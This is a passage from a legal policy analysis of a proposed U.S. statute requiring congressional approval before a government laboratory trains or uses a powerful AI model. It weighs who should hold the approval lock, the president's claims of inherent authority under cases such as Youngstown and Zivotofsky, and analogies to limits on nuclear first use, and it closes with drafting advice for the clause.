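| Energy secretary | The president can fire a secretary who refuses and appoint one who agrees | The secretary has no reason to refuse |
| An officer of Congress | The president cannot fire the officer, but a court might bar Congress from controlling the lock | A refusal would work like a legislative veto |
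| A five-member executive board, with three votes needed | Firing the members leaves the lock closed | The run has to wait if too few members are in office |
| The laboratory, the testers and the chipmaker, who must all agree | The president has to win over three organisations | Any of the three can block a lawful run |

The board is probably the best choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members before an agency may act, and that the Senate can refuse to confirm new members. The president could fire all five members under Slaughter, but then nobody would have the authority to open the lock. The statute would have to forbid temporary appointments, or the president could immediately fill the board with acting members.

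The Senate could misuse the same rule by leaving the board empty after Congress had approved a run. To prevent this, the statute could require the board to issue the licence as soon as a resolution became law, with no power to reconsider the decision. It could also keep members in office until the Senate confirmed their successors, unless the president removed them. For the emergency exception, the board could sign a single-use licence in advance, limited to 2×10²⁶ operations. The president might use it without a real emergency, but the machine would stop at that limit.

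## Whether a president could lawfully ignore the requirement

Penalties, locks and lawsuits all depend on the statute being valid. A president's lawyers could argue that parts of it are invalid because the Constitution gives the president some exclusive powers that Congress cannot take away. If they were right about the laboratory, it could start its 100-day training run without approval and without breaking any valid law. They would probably be wrong about the training run, but their argument would get stronger as the model came closer to being used in combat.

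### The argument for inherent authority

Inherent authority is power that a president claims directly from the Constitution, without a statute. For the laboratory's model, the argument would run as follows:

1. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces.
2. The model is a military instrument.
3. Creating a military instrument and using it are command decisions.
4. Congress may not control command decisions.

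If all four premises are true, the president may train and use the model whatever Congress has enacted.

The president is commander in chief, but Alexander Hamilton explained that title as meaning only "first General and Admiral", and generals work under rules that others make. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, provide a navy, and make rules for governing both.

The model would be only partly a military instrument, since the same weights could be used to plan an air raid or check tax returns. A link to a war effort is also not enough. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 because the army in Korea needed steel for weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Jackson wrote that command of the army and navy did not make the president commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

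The third premise is the weakest because it treats creating a weapon and using it as the same kind of decision. Commanders choose which weapon to fire at which target, but Congress has always largely decided which weapons the country will build. Jackson wrote of the president that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command", and presidents obeyed when Congress held back the MX missile and low-yield warheads.

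Lawyers disagree most about whether Congress may control command decisions. In a Civil War case, Ex parte Milligan (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may legislate for war except where a law "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Presidents' lawyers often quote this, but Chase was writing separately from the majority, and the president lost the case. In *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Congressional Research Service, Mulligan (2017) found no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations. This is limited support for Congress, because judges usually find a reason not to decide such disputes.

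### Jackson's three categories

Courts usually start with Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman's seizure of the steel mills was illegal. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject, and the Court later adopted his reasoning.

If Congress has authorised an act, the president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he is in a "zone of twilight", where either branch might have the power to act. If he acts against a statute, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he has only "his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter".

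The president's authority to order the laboratory's run could fall into each of the three categories in turn. No statute forbids the run today, so his authority would be in the zone of twilight, or in the strongest category if the Energy Department's existing laws cover the run. After the approval requirement became law, his power to give the same order would be at its lowest ebb. A joint resolution of approval would then move it to the strongest category.

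A president who acts against the will of Congress can still win, but only by showing that Congress has no power over the matter. Jackson called such a presidential power "conclusive and preclusive," meaning that it settles the question and shuts Congress out.

### What a president would have to prove

In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told navy captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little seized one, and in Little v. Barreme (1804) the Supreme Court held that he had acted illegally. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had passed no law on the subject, but Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports. Little had to pay damages even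 though he had followed orders, so a laboratory director could not safely assume that a presidential order would make an unapproved training run legal.

Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006) had a similar result. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush set up military commissions to try suspected terrorists. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, challenged his trial, and the Court ruled 5–3 that the commissions broke rules Congress had made for military justice. The majority added in a footnote that even if the president could have created commissions on his own, he could not disregard limits that Congress had imposed under its own war powers, a point Bush's lawyers had not disputed.

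In Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a president who had defied a statute, the situation in which presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". A 2002 law let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports as their place of birth. The State Department refused, because presidents had avoided taking a position on which country Jerusalem belonged to. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states and their territory, and that Congress could not make him contradict himself in a passport. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before let a president defy an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

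The majority in Zivotofsky relied on the Constitution's provision that the president receives ambassadors, on long practice, and on the country's need for a single position about which governments it recognises. A president who wanted to start the laboratory's training run without approval would have a weaker case on each point. The Constitution gives Congress control of public money and of what military forces the country has. In practice, presidents have accepted votes on new weapons. No foreign government has to know where the United States stands on a training run while Congress considers it, although the need for a single position would be a stronger argument during a crisis. The majority also refused to hold that the president has exclusive power over foreign affairs in general.

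### Two centuries of practice

Past practice matters more if the courts have decided little. In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, Barron and Lederman (2008), law professors who have also worked at OLC, examined how presidents had responded to limits on their military powers since the Constitution took effect. They found that Congress had often regulated how wars were fought and how the forces were made up, and that until recently presidents had generally accepted this as legitimate. They concede that history does not settle the constitutional question. A president may obey a law he considers invalid because he needs votes for something else, so obedience is only moderate evidence that presidents thought they had to obey.

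According to Mulligan, they also accept that the president must keep some core power to supervise the army and navy. Congress presumably could not put a general under a committee's command. The board that would hold the laboratory's electronic keys raises a similar problem, because if it could lock a model that soldiers were using in combat, it could overrule their commander. The board should therefore release the key once for each approved military use and have no further say over that use.

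OLC has often taken a much broader view of presidential power. In a 1996 opinion that Mulligan cites, it said Congress may not "unduly constrain or inhibit" the president's decisions about military missions in the field. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, it advised in a memo that the method, timing and nature of the response were "for the President alone" to decide. In 2009 the Justice Department announced that some of OLC's positions from that period no longer reflected its views, but OLC had not withdrawn the memo when Mulligan wrote.

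The Bush administration acted on that theory in secret. From October 2001 the National Security Agency intercepted some international calls of people in the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. The Justice Department argued that Congress had permitted it by authorising force against al-Qaeda, and that the surveillance law would be unconstitutional if it prevented the program. In January 2007 the administration put the surveillance under the supervision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the argument. A president whose lawyers privately decided that the approval requirement was invalid could have finished many 100-day training runs in the four years before the program was revealed.

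Presidents also assert such powers in signing statements, issued when they sign a bill. In December 2005 Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees but wrote that he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief. If President Trump signed a defence bill containing an approval requirement, he would probably make a similar reservation, as he did for 25 sections of last year's defence law. A signing statement does not change the statute, but officials would learn from it which side the president's lawyers were likely to take.

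*On the Commander in Chief Power* (Luban 2008) distinguishes two claims that the Bush administration made together. The first is that the Constitution bars the other branches from second-guessing the commander in chief. The second is that they should not do so, as a matter of common sense about who is fit to make such decisions. The second claim may be a good reason for Congress to defer to a president during a battle, but it does not make a statute invalid, and it has little force months before a planned training run.

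The best-known scholar on the president's side is John Yoo, who wrote much of OLC's advice after September 11. He argues that the framers wanted presidents to take the initiative in war and expected Congress to restrain them mainly by withholding money. Even on this theory, Congress could refuse to fund the laboratory's training run.

### Funding, training, civilian use and combat

The answer therefore depends on what the president does without approval.

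| Act | Congress's main powers | The president's best reply | Likely result if a court decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding the run | Public money | Congress may not use its control of money to take over a presidential power | Congress wins |
| Training the model | Public money, federal property, and providing the armed forces | A foreign threat makes the run part of the country's defence | Congress very probably wins |
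| Use in civilian agencies | Creating agencies and defining their powers | The president must control how officials carry out the law | Congress probably wins |
| Use in combat | Declaring war, and making rules for the armed forces | Choosing among weapons is part of command | Uncertain |

Congress has used its control of money to stop combat. In 1973 it barred spending on American military action in or over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after 15 August "unless specifically authorized hereafter by Congress". The law thus required congressional approval for further combat there, and President Nixon ended the bombing of Cambodia on the deadline. The Supreme Court has struck down spending conditions that undercut a presidential pardon or punished named officials, but refusing to pay for computation does neither.

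Presidents have challenged Congress's control of spending more aggressively since 2025. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026) cites a count of more than 160 lawsuits. In two of the cases that reached the Supreme Court, over cancelled education and health research grants, the justices mostly decided which court should hear claims for the money. In those disputes, the president refused to spend money that Congress had provided. A president who ignored the requirement would be spending money on the laboratory that Congress had withheld, which is much harder to defend because the Constitution expressly forbids it.

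For training, Congress can also rely on its power to make rules for federal property, because the chips, the building and the finished weights would belong to the United States. The president's strongest reply would be that he has the power to repel attacks, which the Supreme Court recognised in the Prize Cases (1863) when it upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports. But Lincoln faced an armed rebellion, and Congress had not forbidden the blockade. A rival country that trains a better model has not attacked anyone, and a 100-day training run would almost certainly be too slow to repel a sudden attack.

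In civilian agencies, the president would have to rely on his general executive power. The Supreme Court strengthened that power this year by striking down limits on firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, and a president might argue that he must be equally free to choose the AI that does his officials' work. But the Court was protecting his control over people who exercise authority that Congress has given them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still withdraw that authority or abolish the agency. If Congress can abolish a benefits office, it can almost certainly bar the office from using an unapproved model to decide claims.

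A president's case for ignoring the requirement would be stronger for intelligence work than for civilian use, but weaker than for combat. Presidents have long claimed some inherent power to spy on foreign governments, so a ban on using the model to read intercepted foreign messages would be easier to challenge than a ban on using it to investigate Americans.

### Nuclear first use

The closest analogy to a ban on using the laboratory's model in combat is a ban on a president using nuclear weapons first in a war. Congress has argued for half a century about whether it could impose one. The question has never reached a court because Congress has never passed such a law.

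In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed requiring a president to get Congress's explicit permission before using nuclear weapons, unless Congress had declared war or the president was responding to a nuclear attack. Senator Jacob Javits was unsure that this was constitutional. He was sure Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he thought that once Congress had put it there, the decision about when to use it might belong to the commander in chief. The Senate defeated the proposal 68 to 10, though much of the debate was about other matters.

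Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, revived the idea in a form meant to work in a crisis. Stone (1984), in *Common Ground*, argued that the president must be able to answer a nuclear attack alone because he might have only minutes. He would have time to consult before using nuclear weapons first, Stone argued, because no conventional war is lost in minutes. Stone did not think all of Congress could act quickly or secretly enough, so he proposed a committee of about a dozen senior members, a majority of whom would have to consent. The secretary of state would confirm the vote to the defence secretary before the order went out.

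The previous year's decision in *Chadha* was a problem because the committee's consent would lift a legal ban. Stone replied that the Court had been thinking about ordinary regulation, where Congress can take its time, and that the committee would exercise Congress's own power over war. He also suggested that the chambers could write their internal rules so that the committee's decision counted as an act of Congress.

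The Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) records a November 1985 debate in which constitutional lawyers disagreed about the plan. Allan Ides described the statute as a congressional ban that a committee could lift, and he thought both parts were valid. Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, argued that *Chadha* did not apply where Congress and the president share power over foreign policy. John Norton Moore thought the committee was unconstitutional and doubted that Congress could impose even the ban. Stephen Carter thought Congress could no longer decide whether a conflict began, but could halt one only by a vote of at least one full chamber.

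Moore was probably right about the committee, because *Chadha* contains no exception for urgent matters and the majority accepted that lawmaking would sometimes be slow and clumsy. Stone's plan also had critics who wanted Congress to have more control. The Los Angeles Times' *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First* argued that a small committee had no more right than a president to put the whole country at risk.

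A committee like Stone's is unnecessary for the laboratory, because officials plan a large training run months ahead. Even for nuclear weapons, lack of time was a weaker excuse for not consulting Congress than it sounded. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations told the 1985 conference that presidents had already promised to consult NATO allies before first use, a process that could take hours or days, but had made no such arrangement with Congress.

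Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu avoided the *Chadha* problem in a bill they introduced in 2016 and again in January 2017. It would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had passed a declaration of war that expressly authorised the strike. Both chambers and the president take part in a declaration of war, so the bill set a true approval requirement. The requirement was also very strict, as Congress last declared war during the Second World War. In November 2017 a Senate committee held the first hearing in over forty years on the president's nuclear powers, but according to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* it could not agree on what to do. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

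Opponents of such laws compare them to an order from Congress to move a particular unit from one hill to another. Robert Turner, a scholar of national security law, argued that choosing among the weapons in the arsenal is the same kind of decision. Supporters reply that Congress creates the forces, and that this power would mean little if Congress could not attach conditions. Supporters have the better argument about general rules, because Congress can decide in advance that some weapons are too dangerous for one person to use alone, even though it cannot sensibly direct troop movements from Washington. The opponents' comparison is more convincing when a ban would stop the president from defending the country against an attack already under way. The Markey-Lieu bill would have that effect if the attackers had not used nuclear weapons, and Mulligan thinks such a case would be more likely to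 test the constitutional limits.

Javits's distinction supports the approval requirement. Before Congress approves a deployment, the laboratory's model is not yet in the arsenal, so refusing approval is more like declining to buy a bomber than like telling a pilot where to fly. The president would have two good replies. First, the armed forces update their software constantly, so he could call the new model an improvement to an existing system. Second, if an approval expired during a war, Congress would be taking away a weapon that soldiers were relying on. End dates for military uses therefore carry more legal risk than the first vote, and Congress should avoid setting one that could fall during a campaign.

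### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In the biggest recent decision on presidential power, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump had used the 1977 law, which lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency, to impose tariffs on nearly every country.

The case does not settle how much inherent authority a president has. Trump's lawyers conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the justices only had to interpret the statute. They expressly declined to address what powers a president might have in wartime. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* points out that even the main dissent relied on the statute rather than on an inherent presidential power.

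The decision would help Congress more if the president claimed that an older law, such as the Defense Production Act, already allowed the laboratory's run. Roberts and two other justices applied the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to show that Congress clearly authorised an extraordinary power. They rejected exceptions for emergency laws and, in the case of tariffs, for foreign affairs. But the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that this part of the opinion is not binding, because the other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Congress should therefore write an express ban rather than rely on the doctrine.

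Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion fits the laboratory's case well. According to Lawfare's summary, Gorsuch judges a power by its source, not by whether it touches foreign affairs. The president's power over an Energy Department machine comes from Congress, so Congress can withdraw it. Gorsuch's reasoning would give Congress much less support for limiting the president's command of troops in battle, which comes from the Constitution.

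In December 2025, in Trump v. Illinois, the Court also refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued, because the government had not identified a source of authority for the military to enforce the law there. The order was preliminary and rested largely on the wording of a statute. Still, most of the justices did not treat the president's title of commander in chief as enough authority for the deployment, which is encouraging for a ban on domestic military use of the model.

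### The safest way to write it

The model clause already relies on Congress's strongest powers, because it withholds authority and money from the laboratory before the run starts. It still needs some additions to protect against claims of inherent presidential authority.

> (k) *Constitutional basis.* (1) Congress enacts this section under its powers over public money, federal property, executive agencies and the armed forces. (2) A declaration of war, an authorization of military force or an emergency law permits a covered act only if it names the act and refers to this section. (3) The bans on spending, training, civilian use and military use are separate. If a court holds one ban invalid in some circumstances, that ban stays in force in all other circumstances, and the other bans stay in force. (4) If a joint resolution permits the armed forces to use a model, this section does not restrict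 the targets, timing or place of an operation that keeps to the approved uses and safeguards. (5) A president who claims constitutional authority to carry out a covered act without approval shall send both chambers the legal reasons before the act begins.

Paragraph (2) responds to Hamdi v. Rumsfeld (2004), which a president's lawyers would certainly cite. In 1971 Congress barred the government from detaining a citizen except under an act of Congress. In Hamdi, five justices accepted that the authorisation of force against al-Qaeda was such an act, though that law never mentions detention. A president could likewise argue that a law authorising "all necessary and appropriate force" against some enemy had approved the laboratory's run. OLC might still argue, as it did over Kosovo, that one Congress cannot tell the next how to express its approval, but paragraph (2) would give a court a clear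 instruction to apply.

Paragraph (3) matters most because the ban is legally weakest when applied to combat. The fallback in subsection (g) preserves the prohibition if a court strikes down another part of the section, but it does not cover a ruling that the prohibition itself is partly invalid. If a court held that Congress could not stop the president from using the model against an invading army, the ban on training the next model should survive.

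Paragraph (5) would not stop a president determined to keep the claim secret, as Bush did with the surveillance program. Federal law already requires the attorney general to tell Congress when the Justice Department decides not to enforce a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional, but the attorney general has up to 30 days after the decision to report it. The laboratory could complete nearly a third of its run in that time. The rule on legal opinions in subsection (j) would encourage officials to send the legal reasons sooner.

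Under paragraph (4), Congress gives up some control in return for a safer law. Congress would decide which model the armed forces may use, what tests it must pass and what it must refuse to do, while the president would decide where and when to use it. If the president used an approved model to plan a war that Congress opposed, the approval requirement would not stop him, and Congress would have to rely on the War Powers Resolution and its own control of spending.
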